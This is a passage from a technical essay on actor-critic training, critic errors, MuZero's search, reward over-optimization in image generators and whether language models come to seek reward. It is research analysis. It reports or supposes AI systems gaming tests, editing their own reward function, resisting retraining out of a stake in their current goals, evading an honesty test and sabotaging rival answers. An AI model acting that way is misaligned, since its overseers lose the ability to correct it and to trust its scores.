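The critic's errors did not shrink as training went on. Lin and colleagues explain this with a small graph of states. A planner that looks one step ahead starts on the left, finds a reward of 10 and always goes there, so it never visits an overrated end state elsewhere in the graph. When it later starts on the right, the uncorrected estimate misleads it. An agent that acted on the critic's estimates would have entered the overrated state, received a lower reward than predicted and corrected the error. Their fix keeps the actor close to the actions in the buffer, takes fewer than ten lines of code, and clearly improved results on the humanoid tasks.

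*Dream-MPC* (2026) measured TD-MPC2 on a running dog and found a smaller gap than the humanoid figures show. The gap began as an overestimate and ended as an underestimate, and the paper concludes that the mechanism may be more complex than steady overestimation. The tasks differ, so both results can be right, but the humanoid figures should not be generalized to all critic-trained actors.

Designers still think they must actively suppress overestimation. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces it to uncertainty in the critic's targets and lowers the targets by an amount that depends on that uncertainty. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) discards the largest values from its critic's targets, and performance dropped substantially without that step. REPPO, by contrast, learns on-policy, which let Voelcker and colleagues drop the second critic, but it still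 needed the cap on how far each round moves the actor. When they removed four components in turn, REPPO fell below PPO only without the cap.

During ordinary training, actors drift toward actions their critics overrate, and how far they drift depends on how quickly training tests their choices against real rewards. This happens because they are trained toward the critic's estimate. Like the image generator's exploits, the drift doesn't show that the actor pursues a high score.

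### Wrong slopes behind good estimates

The size of an overestimate is a poor guide to the direction in which the critic pushes its actor, because a small ripple in the critic's values can change their slope a lot. Suppose the critic adds a ripple of 0.05 sin(100a) to the true reward of the worked example. Its values are never off by more than 0.05, but its slope is off by up to 5. At a = 0 the true slope is 2 and the critic's is 7. At a = 0.03 the true slope is 1.94 and the critic's is about −3, so the critic pushes the actor the wrong way.

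D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, made this point precisely. With δ for the true value minus the critic's estimate, the error in the actor's gradient satisfies

‖∇_θJ − ∇̂_θJ‖ ≤ (L / (1 − γ)) · E‖∇_aδ(s, a)‖, at the actor's action a

where L limits how fast the actor's output can change with its weights. Only the slope of the error appears on the right. The error itself doesn't.

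D'Oro and Jaśkowski's algorithm, MAGE, trains the critic's slope directly. The usual training signal is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a). MAGE differentiates that gap with respect to the action and trains the critic to shrink the resulting gradient. The action also affects the next state s′, so MAGE learns a model of the environment to estimate how s′ changes with the action. Training on the slope alone often got stuck in useless solutions, for reasons the researchers could not identify, so they kept the ordinary value error as a second term with a weight of 0.2.

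The MAGE paper compares the two kinds of critic on a pendulum task by fixing a randomly initialised actor, training only the critic, and computing the true slope from a differentiable simulator. MAGE's critic gradually learned the slope, while the ordinary critic "completely fails" to predict it. In full training runs, MAGE learned at least as fast as the alternatives on every task over the first 100,000 steps, but took about twice as much computing time as the same method without slope training.

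The pendulum result weakens one step of the proponent's argument in the LessWrong exchange, the claim that the critic's gradient carries far more information into the actor than a bare reward does. The gradient does contain more numbers, but in this test they were mostly wrong. D'Oro and Jaśkowski were surprised that ordinary methods learn decent policies with such poor slopes. The test used one easy task and an untrained actor, and a critic may do better near a competent policy. Still, an actor is unlikely to end up with a faithful copy of its critic's preferences if the slopes it receives are badly wrong, and wrong in a different way after each refit. The actor is more likely to absorb an error that persists across refits and over a wide range of actions.

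Accurate slopes don't remove the need to control overestimation either. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* also tested MAGE without the double estimation it borrows from TD3, and presents the result as further evidence that reliable training depends on controlling overestimation.

### What probes have found in trained actors

An actor that had absorbed its critic's estimates might carry them in its activations. An experimenter could look for them with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If a simple probe predicts the quantity well, and much better than the same probe trained on the raw input, the network has probably computed that quantity.

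If a critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the actor's average update doesn't change, so training pushes the actor to represent which way to move but not how well things are going. A probe of a critic-trained actor might still decode the critic's value, because value correlates with plain facts such as whether a walking robot is upright. To show that the actor had absorbed its critic's evaluations, the probe would have to recover how the critic ranks actions, and in particular where that ranking is wrong.

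Nobody seems to have probed a DDPG, TD3 or SAC actor to see whether it absorbs the critic's errors. The best work on the internals of trained actors is about planning instead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and can easily make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one moment to the next, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It has no explicit model of the game.

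Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe read only the activations at that square and had 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution by itself. These probes far outperformed ones that read the board directly. Across the board, their predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles the network first planned a shorter route, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could also make the agent form and carry out a different plan by altering the activations that encoded the plan.

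Arthur Guez and colleagues, who designed this network in 2019, trained it with score-function updates using IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm whose critic estimates the value of states. Bush and colleagues used a similar setup. Sokoban's four moves are discrete, which also rules out an ordinary pathwise update.

Later work has begun to explain the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a recurrent Sokoban network and found channels that store future box pushes. The connections between those channels encode how a push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game. *Pacing outside the box* describes a replication of Guez's network that often walks back and forth before it starts on a puzzle, probably to gain time for computation. Giving such a network extra time at the first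 position also makes it play better. Slides for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* give preliminary evidence that a network without recurrence plans across its layers. That weakens Millidge's expectation that a network with a fixed number of steps would have trouble building an internal optimizer, at least for puzzles of this size.

On the definition used here, the Sokoban agent does pursue something. In puzzles it has never seen, it forms plans, revises them when they would fail, and acts on them. These plans are about boxes and squares. The probes did not look for predicted reward or the critic's estimate, and solving the puzzle would raise both, so we can't tell from the results whether the network pursues solved puzzles or a high rating. The results do show that an actor can learn to plan from score-function updates alone. The proponent expected a "huge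 gulf" between PolicyGradientBot and ActorCriticBot, but the inner planner that would make the paint-bucket story come true does not require training through a critic's gradient.

### Actors that share layers with their critic

In many systems, including Guez's Sokoban network, the actor and the critic share all but their last layers. A probe for value will succeed in such a network almost regardless of what the actor does, because the critic's training puts value information into the shared layers.

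*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the ideal representation for a critic distinguishes situations that differ in value, while the ideal one for an actor distinguishes situations that call for different actions. These can conflict. In one case the paper constructs, the critic's ideal representation lacks the information needed to choose the right move, so the actor can do no better than repeat one safe action. Much of the information useful to a critic is also specific to one level of a game and irrelevant to choosing actions, which is an argument for separating the two networks.

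TD-MPC2 is a pathwise example. Its actor reads a compressed state rather than the robot's raw sensor readings, and the method trains the compressor to predict rewards, next states and the critic's values together. The actor's input therefore contains value information before the actor has learned anything.

Sharing layers between the actor and critic makes one part of the proponent's account more plausible, since the actor could learn to use a value estimate that is already available to it. But it may not do so. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to change only the value information in the shared layers and see whether the choice of action changed, as Bush and colleagues did with plans. In Sokoban, for example, a shared layer might encode "this puzzle is nearly solved" for the critic while the actor uses only the planned pushes encoded beside it.

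### An experiment with one critic and two estimators

No study appears to have trained actors with the two estimators against the same critic and then compared what the actors represent or how they behave in new situations. Two studies come close. Voelcker and colleagues replaced REPPO's pathwise update with a score-function update that used the learned Q, but they reported only returns. Each version also gathered its own data, so the critics differed. Park and colleagues extracted several policies from one finished critic, but they too compared scores, and their weighted imitation is not a true score-function update.

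A cleaner design would start from a critic with a known flaw. In a continuous-control version of the stone rooms, the experimenter trains a critic on real returns, adds a fixed bonus for blue stones, and freezes it. Three groups of actors then start from the same weights and train on the same stored states:

- actors that follow the frozen critic's slope
- actors that draw actions, look up their scores from the frozen critic without performing them, and make score-function updates
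- actors that make score-function updates from the real returns of simulated actions, with no critic

The actors need networks separate from the critic's, because a probe of shared layers could find what the critic had learned however the actor was trained. The noise in the actors' updates also needs to match, or a difference between the groups might only reflect that one had learned less. In the worked example, averaging over about ten sampled actions per state would reduce the score-function update's variance to that of the pathwise update, and a robot with many joints would need far more samples.

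The experimenter would use real returns and the critic's scores to measure how far each actor has drifted toward blue. They would then train probes to predict the critic's *error* for each stone on offer from the actor's activations, and check whether these do better than the same probes applied to the raw observation and to actors trained without the critic. Finally, they would change the activations that carry the error to see whether this affects which stone the actor takes.

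Actors trained on the critic's slope and actors trained on the same critic's scores should absorb the bonus for blue to a similar degree, because their average updates are equal. Actors trained on real returns should not absorb it at all. That result would mean the critic is the cause. If the slope itself gives an actor something special, as the proponent holds, the actors trained on it should represent the error more fully than those trained on scores. A marked difference between those two groups would be surprising, and would probably mean that noise had sent them to different peaks.

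In a second phase, the experimenter would unfreeze the critic and train it on real returns to remove the bonus. If the actors' preference for blue fades at the same pace as the critic's bonus, the actors were only tracking the critic's current estimate. If some of the preference remains, or if the actors become quicker to adopt a newly planted flaw, that would be the first sign that they had developed the general habit of seeking out mistakes, as the proponent described.

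The paint test should be run last, and only on actors whose activations encode the critic's error and whose choices depend on it. Even these actors might reach for the blue paint whether or not it sticks to the diamond.

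## Reward, true value and the critic's estimate as different targets

Even an actor that painted diamonds blue only when the paint stuck might be after blue diamonds, a high rating from its critic, or the reward that the rating forecasts. Blue diamonds matter only because of one critic's mistake. Any system with a critic has these more general candidates:

- The *reward signal* is the number r that reaches the learning algorithm after an action, whatever produced it. A press of the reward button counts as much as trash in the bin.
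- The *true expected return*, Q^π(s, a), is what an action is really worth in reward over time.
- The *critic's estimate*, Q_w(s, a), is the critic's forecast of that return.

During successful training, reward, true value and the critic's estimate all rise together, so good training results don't distinguish them. Suppose the tidying robot earns a reward of 1 for every step of ordinary tidying. With γ = 0.99, tidying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the critic has learned this correctly. The critic has no data on the reward button, and it overrates sweeping trash under the rug.

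| Action | Reward at once | True expected return | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy as usual | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Press the button at every step, with nobody to intervene | 50 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Press the button once, after which engineers switch the robot off | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sweep trash under the rug once, then tidy as usual | 0 | 99 | 150 |
| Overwrite the critic's weights, then stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 before, 1,000,000 after |

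A robot that pursues the immediate reward presses the button even if the engineers will then switch it off. One that pursues the true return presses it only if nobody will intervene. One that pursues the critic's estimate ignores the button and sweeps trash under the rug. The estimate of 0 for the button is an assumption, since a critic's output for something that was not in its training data could be almost anything.

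"Pursuing the critic's estimate" can mean two things, which lead to different behavior when a robot can overwrite its critic's weights. A robot that takes whichever action its present critic rates highest leaves the weights alone, because that critic rates the overwrite 0, while a robot that wants the critic's output to be a large number overwrites them. The LessWrong proponent's agent that wanted a million dollars consulted its present critic, which is why it refused to deceive itself. The agents with critics that engineers build also consult their present critics, and the rest of this discussion concerns them.

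### The pizza test applied to each target

In Turner's test, an agent chooses between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. An agent that pursues the reward signal takes the reward, so it is a reward optimizer. An agent that pursues the true return also takes the reward, unless doing so would lose it more reward later.

An agent that follows its critic's estimate takes whichever option the critic rates higher, and that rating depends on the critic's past data. If reward has always arrived with pizza, the critic has probably learned to predict high value when pizza is present. Given a choice between pizza without reward and reward without pizza, the agent may then take the pizza, whereas a reward optimizer would take the reward.

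By analogy with Turner's term, a *critic optimizer* is an agent that earns high estimates from its critic and reliably prefers a high estimate without reward to reward without a high estimate. The robot with the rug is a critic optimizer because it gives up a reward of 1 for an estimate of 150 and would pass up the unguarded button, which is worth 5,000.

A critic optimizer therefore isn't a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, but the two differ only to the extent that the critic is wrong. If the critic were right about every action in every state, the critic optimizer would make the same choices as an agent that pursues the true return. Training moves the critic's estimates toward the true values wherever it has data. Suppose engineers repeat the pizza offer a thousand times while the critic keeps learning, and the agent sometimes tries the bare reward. The critic's estimate for the bare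 reward rises, its estimate for the unrewarded pizza falls, and the agent switches to the reward without any change in its decision rule.

A critic optimizer could still do as much harm as a reward optimizer. People usually worry that a reward optimizer will seize the reward signal. A critic optimizer has no particular reason to do that, but it will take actions its critic overrates, and a better planner can find more of them. Many of these actions will be unlike anything in the training data, and the critic is least reliable on such actions.

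Engineers would also lose a means of control. They can expect a reward optimizer to respond when they withhold reward, but withholding it from a critic optimizer changes nothing until someone uses the missing reward to retrain the critic. A critic optimizer that foresees the retraining has a reason to prevent it, because afterwards it would do less of what its present critic rates highly. Turner uses the same argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* to explain why a robot that cares about clean rooms would avoid the reward button, but here the robot cares about the wrong thing.

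### Agents that consult a value estimate

DQN always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it is a critic optimizer by design. With the estimates in the table, it would sweep the trash under the rug.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses its estimates in a more elaborate way. It plays board games and Atari video games without knowing their rules. One network turns what the program observes into an internal state. A second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. A third takes an internal state and predicts its value and a probability for each next action. These probabilities help MuZero choose which moves to examine.

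Before each move, MuZero runs a number of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts from the present state and follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 1.25 · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average score of the simulations that have gone through this action so far, P is the probability suggested by the policy network, n is how often the search has tried the action, and N is how often it has tried all the actions from that state. (The factor of 1.25 grows very slowly with N.) When a simulation reaches a state that the search has not examined before, MuZero adds up the predicted rewards along the way and the predicted value at the end:

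G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) r_l + γ^l v

It uses G to update the averages along the path. It then samples a move, with probabilities that depend on how many times the search visited each one. Every number in G is a prediction, and real rewards are used only to train the networks that make these predictions.

### Swapping the critic

A simple test distinguishes agents that consult a critic from actors that a critic has trained. After training, an experimenter replaces the critic with one that ranks actions differently, changes nothing else, and watches what the agent does next.

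In the worked example from earlier sections, the correct critic peaks at action 1 and the faulty one at action 2. Suppose DDPG has trained an actor to output 1 with the correct critic. If the faulty critic then replaces the correct one and the actor is frozen, the actor still outputs 1, because it doesn't use the critic to compute its output. An agent that searches for the action its critic rates highest would output 2 on its next step after the same swap. If training continues after the swap, the DDPG actor moves toward 2 gradually. With updates of a tenth of the gradient, it reaches 1.2 after one update and 1.89 after ten.

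*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) explains the underlying difference by looking at when learning stops. After a training cut-off, an agent can still optimize its actions, but feedback no longer changes what it aims for. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both processes run at once. The actor must therefore be frozen for a swap test, because testing it during training would measure both processes together.

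Many systems lie between these extremes. OPEX, which Park and colleagues tried, shifts a trained actor's action slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate before the robot performs it, so swapping the critic would change each action slightly. MuZero's response depends on how much it searches. Suppose it must choose between a blue stone and a white one, and its policy network, trained under the old value estimates, gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The experimenter then installs a new value function that rates the white stone 1 and the blue stone 0. If the first simulation goes to the blue stone, the search formula sends the next six there too, because an untried action also starts with an average value of 0. The eighth goes to the white stone and returns a value of 1. All the remaining simulations go there as well, so after 50 simulations the white stone has 43 visits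 and the blue stone has 7. MuZero will probably take the white stone, although its policy network still gives the blue one a higher probability.

With only one simulation, MuZero follows the policy network, so the swap would have no effect. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a fully trained MuZero still played Atari well with one simulation. They suggest that the policy network had absorbed the benefits of search, which is plausible because MuZero trains that network to match the search's visit counts. An experimenter who ran the swap test on MuZero with few simulations could therefore mistake it for a frozen actor.

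The test also cannot distinguish a frozen actor that has no goals from one that is still pursuing something the old critic rated highly, since both could ignore the swap. It shows only whether the agent's choices depend on the critic's current outputs. By this standard, DDPG's actor is not a critic optimizer, however closely it followed the critic in training.

### What MuZero's search maximizes

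Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates Turner's idea for readers who think of reward as a biscuit given to a dog. Ringer points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the model never receives the reward, and that training is more like selectively breeding the dogs that sit on command.

In the comments, Ringer considered systems where this picture might fail. He thought MuZero's search does "want" plans that "score highly according to the system's value function", which differ from plans that get high reward. He wasn't sure of the details and could not remember whether the search also uses predicted rewards. If it does, he said, it would be fair to describe the whole system as wanting reward.

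The predicted rewards make up the first part of G, but often only a small part. In Atari, MuZero uses γ = 0.997, so a steady reward of 1 per step is worth about 333. If a simulation looks five steps ahead, the predicted rewards supply about 5 of that, and the value estimate supplies the rest. The predicted rewards can matter more when the moves being compared differ mainly in what happens soon. In Go, chess and shogi, there are no rewards before the end of the game, so the value estimate supplies nearly all of G.

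More importantly, these rewards are only predicted, so a search whose networks had no data on a reward button would not particularly favor pressing it. Ringer's first answer is therefore closer to the truth than the one he offered to adopt. MuZero's search is a critic optimizer whose "critic" includes a model of the immediate reward. In familiar situations, where its predictions are accurate, it chooses much as a reward optimizer would.

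### Gwern's objection and Turner's reply

The pseudonymous writer gwern has argued on LessWrong that Turner's claim covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which gwern calls a narrow and "largely obsolete" class of agents. Gwern argues that systems that plan do optimize reward, and that they are the ones that matter because they can act on changes without first experiencing the consequences. Experiments with MuZero give some support to the idea that planning improves performance. MuZero beat the best model-free program of the time in 42 of 57 Atari games. When Schrittwieser and colleagues retrained its network on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning and no search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

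Turner limited the scope of his essay, but he thinks its lesson applies more widely. He accepts that a program optimizes reward if it searches with an explicit reward at the end of every line of play. He doesn't think this describes AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which knows the rules of its games but judges unfinished positions with a learned network. That network might have learned to value something that merely accompanied winning, such as capturing pieces, and the search would then favor moves that lead to it.

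Gwern replied that enough search would remove any such mistake. As the tree grows, more of its branches reach the end of the game, where the real result replaces the network's guess. In gwern's view, the network is only a cache that saves search. Programs of this kind do give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make a win more certain, which one would not expect of a program that valued captures for their own sake.

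Whether gwern's or Turner's description fits AlphaZero better depends on how far its search gets. When the search reaches a finished game, it uses the true result, so gwern is right about what it would do with unlimited time. But with 800 simulations per move, the search examines at most about 800 new positions. In the middle of a game of Go, very few of the lines it searches can reach the end, so the learned network determines most choices. Turner's description fits those moves better, although training on finished games continually corrects the network.

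Gwern's argument does not carry over to MuZero, because its search never uses true results. It treats finished games like any other state and relies on the network's own value. More search therefore brings MuZero closer to the best plan according to its learned model, including that model's errors. In Go this hardly mattered. MuZero did about as well as it would have with a perfect simulator, even when it searched about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari its scores improved only up to about 100 simulations and then declined slightly, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. A comment on *Planning in LLMs* similarly warns that programs searching for answers a language model rates highly would at best end up exploiting that model.

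Gwern has a second argument, which applies even to the methods Turner names. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs until it always pulls the left lever, and then the rewards switch. With its weights frozen, the network keeps pulling the left lever. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can be trained with the same algorithm through many such switches. With its weights frozen, it might pull the wrong lever five times, receive nothing, and switch to the other. The training algorithm is still model-free, but the network it produced keeps track of which lever is likely to give a reward.

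By the definition used here, that network pursues reward, since it changes its choices when their effect on the reward changes. A score-function update can therefore produce such an agent, but this doesn't refute Turner's forecast, which concerns what trained agents will primarily value. The pizza test doesn't apply to the lever network, because the levers offer no task apart from the reward. The network needed to observe its rewards and train in an environment where the payoffs kept changing, which suggests looking for reward-seeking actors under similar conditions. A standard DDPG actor receives no rewards as input, so it would have to infer them from its observations.

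### Training through the reward itself

When an actor is trained through a critic, one can always argue that it was trained toward a forecast of reward rather than reward itself. This argument doesn't apply to some image generators, whose weights are updated directly with the gradient of the reward function.

These generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and gradually remove it over many steps until a picture matching the text prompt appears. The reward comes from a second network that scores the finished picture, such as one trained on people's choices between pairs of images. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) explains that a network imitating human preference has a gradient, although human preference itself does not.

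Two methods from 2023 established the approach. One of them, AlignProp, introduced in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), treats the whole chain of denoising steps as one policy. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the set-up in reinforcement-learning terms, where the state is the noise and the prompt, and the action is the finished image. Each episode has a single action and a single reward, so the reward and the return are the same number, which the evaluator computes exactly.

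The other method is DRaFT, by Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. It adjusts the weights to raise

J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

where c is the prompt, x_T is the starting noise, and "sample" is the denoising process. The gradient of this average is a pathwise update. In principle it runs back through all 50 denoising steps, but Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew out of control over long chains, and that following only the last step gave the best results for the computing time.

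In tests on prompts that named 45 common animals, with a reward model that rates how attractive a picture is from 1 to 10, DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a score-function method. The pictures improved at first, then collapsed into very similar images with high scores. In another experiment, the reward was an image classifier's confidence that a picture showed a cat, while the prompt asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The trained generator kept the animal's shape but gave it a cat-like texture, which was enough to fool the classifier.

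More recent work finds the same pattern across many reward models. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes *semantic collapse*, where the pictures no longer show what the prompt asked for, from *diversity collapse*, where they all look alike. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that generators trained on rewards that check verifiable facts, such as whether the requested objects are present, often left out or simplified the background.

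Many methods add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, but this mostly delays exploits. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* compared runs with and without the penalty at the same reward level and found similar exploits. Training on several rewards at once helped more. Clark and colleagues got their best results by scaling down the weight changes after training, which blends the trained generator smoothly with the original.

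Score-function methods have the same trouble, so pathwise training isn't the cause. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) reports over-saturated colours, exaggerated features and unnatural layouts in generators trained by reinforcement learning. In the comparison of methods in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), the sample pictures for both DDPO and DRaFT had to come from the last version saved before serious collapse. We would expect this, since the two kinds of update are equal on average. A generator trained with the reward's gradient reaches the reward model's mistakes much sooner, but one trained on reward scores alone also reaches them.

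Over-optimization is strong evidence that training pushed the generators toward the reward model's score, including the parts of the score that nobody wanted. As with the imagined face generator and its classifier, it is not evidence that the generators want a high score. If an engineer replaced the reward model after training, the generators would keep producing the same pictures. The pizza test doesn't apply to them because they can't seize the reward signal and never face a choice between reward and the task. The proposed explanations for the collapse don't involve a goal inside the generators either. *Explore or Converge?* (2026), for example, attributes it to optimizing an identical reward at successive denoising steps, which encourages shortcuts that add up.

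DOODL, which Clark and colleagues use for comparison, shows what pursuing the score would look like in this setting. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged and, for each new picture, searches for starting noise that makes the reward model's score as high as possible. Swapping the reward model would change the next picture at once. The system as a whole pursues the score because it uses the reward model while it works, even though its generator has had no reward training.

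The image generators are therefore evidence against any argument that infers a desire for reward directly from training on the reward's gradient. They were trained directly on that gradient and learned to make certain kinds of pictures. They are much weaker evidence about agents that can plan, because a generator that maps a prompt and noise to a picture has little opportunity to reason about how its output is scored.

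Even so, an experiment could test for a simple form of reward pursuit. Some reward models score a picture based on the prompt as well as the picture itself, so the kind of picture that scores highest can change from one prompt to the next. Clark and colleagues noticed that their generator sometimes produced elaborate pictures even when the prompt called for a plain style. An experimenter could collect prompts for which the reward model scores plain pictures higher. If the generator still produced elaborate ones, it would be repeating a style that training had rewarded on other prompts, even though that style earned less reward on these.

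## What this means for reward-seeking in language models

After pretraining, developers mostly train language models with score-function methods such as PPO and GRPO, because text is made of discrete tokens and a critic has no gradient with respect to a discrete choice. If language models come to seek reward, they probably do so without following a critic's gradient, so the question is whether ordinary reinforcement is enough to produce reward-seeking.

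### Turner's position since 2025

Language models fall within the scope Turner set for his claim, even if gwern is right that the scope is too narrow. By 2025 they were cheating on their tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether this refuted his claim. In December 2025 he answered that it did not, because researchers were using the term *reward hacking* for two different behaviours. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program that was supposed to compute them. In *reward optimization*, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Turner thinks nearly all the observed cheating is specification gaming, whereas his claim was about reward optimization.

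Turner's evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic trained its model Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to change its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. His thesis predicts a low rate, but a model that wanted reward and rarely thought of editing its reward function would also do so rarely.

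Turner concedes that the evidence is incomplete. Choosing actions because they bring reward is also reward optimization, even without tampering, and he knows of no reliable test for it. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it might want reward for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or be imitating what it has read about AI.

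Turner now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. Pretraining data includes claims that smart AIs always chase reward, and models may act out that stereotype. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. Most importantly, a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He used to argue that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, when an agent knows nothing about reward, but he no longer endorses that argument for language models. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he noted that he had not yet analysed what pretraining would change.

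Even so, he predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He would consider himself wrong if a published result showed a trained system that, across varied tasks, chose getting more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward at least 70 percent of the time. Standard reinforcement learning must have produced this preference, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of it. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. He makes a second prediction about a stricter test, in which the result must also hold in a model trained without text about AI, or be shown in some other way not to come from imitating stereotypes.

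The condition about influencing the signal makes Turner's 2025 forecast harder to disprove than his 2022 thesis. An agent that reliably took the reward over the pizza was a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition, but it would count against the forecast only if it also interfered with the signal.

### Why this route needs no critic

Turner now takes seriously a route to reward-seeking that starts from a concept the network already has. Predicting text about exams, code reviews and AI training requires some representation of what a grader will reward. As the example with two weights in a row showed, an update can connect a feature the network already computes to behaviour that the feature has never influenced.

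The size of the push is easy to work out. Suppose a model thinks about how its answer will be graded in a fraction p of its answers. Those answers succeed with probability c₁, and the others with probability c₀. The average reward is

J = p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₀

If z is the log-odds of thinking about the grader, the gradient is

∂J/∂z = p(1 − p)(c₁ − c₀)

This expression contains no critic, and a score-function update can estimate it from sampled answers and their rewards. The gradient depends on how often the model already thinks about the grader and how much that helps. With c₁ = 0.6 and c₀ = 0.4, raising p from 1 percent to 10 percent increases the gradient about ninefold, from about 0.002 to 0.018. Pretraining therefore matters a great deal, because it sets the starting value of p.

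Thinking about the grader helps a model get reward only if the grader's criteria differ from the task as the model would otherwise understand it, or are easier to work out than the task. Christiano's and Finnveden's objections to Turner rely on this condition, and real reward signals often meet it.

A critic that scored untried reasoning could still make a difference if the behaviour were very rare. If it appeared in one answer in a million, a training run might never sample it, in which case sampled rewards could not reinforce it. But language models largely don't need such a critic, because pretraining already makes the behaviour common enough to sample.

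### Which motives training would favour

Whether training favors reward-seeking depends on which other motives it competes with. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, compare motives using a causal diagram of a coding model. In the diagram, the model's actions determine which tests pass and how a reward model scores the answer. These determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns of thought have influence once the model is in use. Mallen and Shlegeris then place a candidate motive on the diagram and ask whether a model that pursued it competently would cause that motive to gain influence.

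Three kinds of motive come out on top:

- *Fitness-seekers* pursue their own selection or one of its close causes, such as reward.
- *Schemers* pursue something that being selected would help them get, such as long-term power.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower drives that together produce high-reward behaviour, such as a drive to pass tests and another to please the reward model.

Since all three kinds of model can score equally well, Mallen and Shlegeris agree with Turner that selecting for reward doesn't single out reward-seekers. They disagree with him about the motive the developers intended. If breaking instructions sometimes earns more reward than following them, training favors all three over a model that simply wants to follow instructions. They also give a reason to doubt that kludges will last. Whenever a model has no tailored drive for a new kind of training task but knows what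 would score well, training strengthens whatever general motive made use of that knowledge.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect this competition to finish during training. Current models often complete reinforcement learning without ever trying hacks that would have earned reward, so their behaviour stays close to what pretraining gave them. They add that their behavioral selection model would be of little use if each update depended heavily on earlier ones. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, notes that it also omits how a language model's own reflection affects its motives.

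*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, divides the first group further. One model might want high reward for the whole episode, while another might care only about the return that follows its current action. A third, an influence-seeker, might want to remain in use and be willing to give up reward for it. Redwood proposes what it calls an honest test, which is close to Turner's pizza test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated container, and the model knows that they may withdraw or retrain it if it misuses that control. An ideal reward-seeker that believes the offer sets its reward to the maximum anyway. An influence-seeker declines to do so and goes undetected, so repeatedly training against models that fail the test could end up favouring influence-seekers.

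The details of score-function algorithms may affect which kind of fitness-seeker emerges. PPO's clipping stops returns beyond a certain size from adding reinforcement, which Redwood Research suggests could favour a model that cares about its future influence over one that cares about return. In GRPO, if four answers to a prompt earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first gets a normalized score of 1. If the model could make the second answer fail while writing the first, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the first answer's score would rise to 1.73. GRPO could therefore, in principle, reward sabotage. Both suggestions are speculative, and neither involves a critic's gradient.

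### A mathematical model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) expresses some of these arguments mathematically. It sorts a model's answers in each training environment into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own chance of success, called its skill, and both skills can eventually reach the same maximum. The more often the model uses a kind of reasoning, the faster the matching skill improves. Progress in one environment also carries over to others, depending on how similar they are.

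In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the ordinary skill in two ways. It may work better from the start, provided that the ordinary skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it may start equal and improve faster. If the ordinary skill reaches the maximum first, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops growing.

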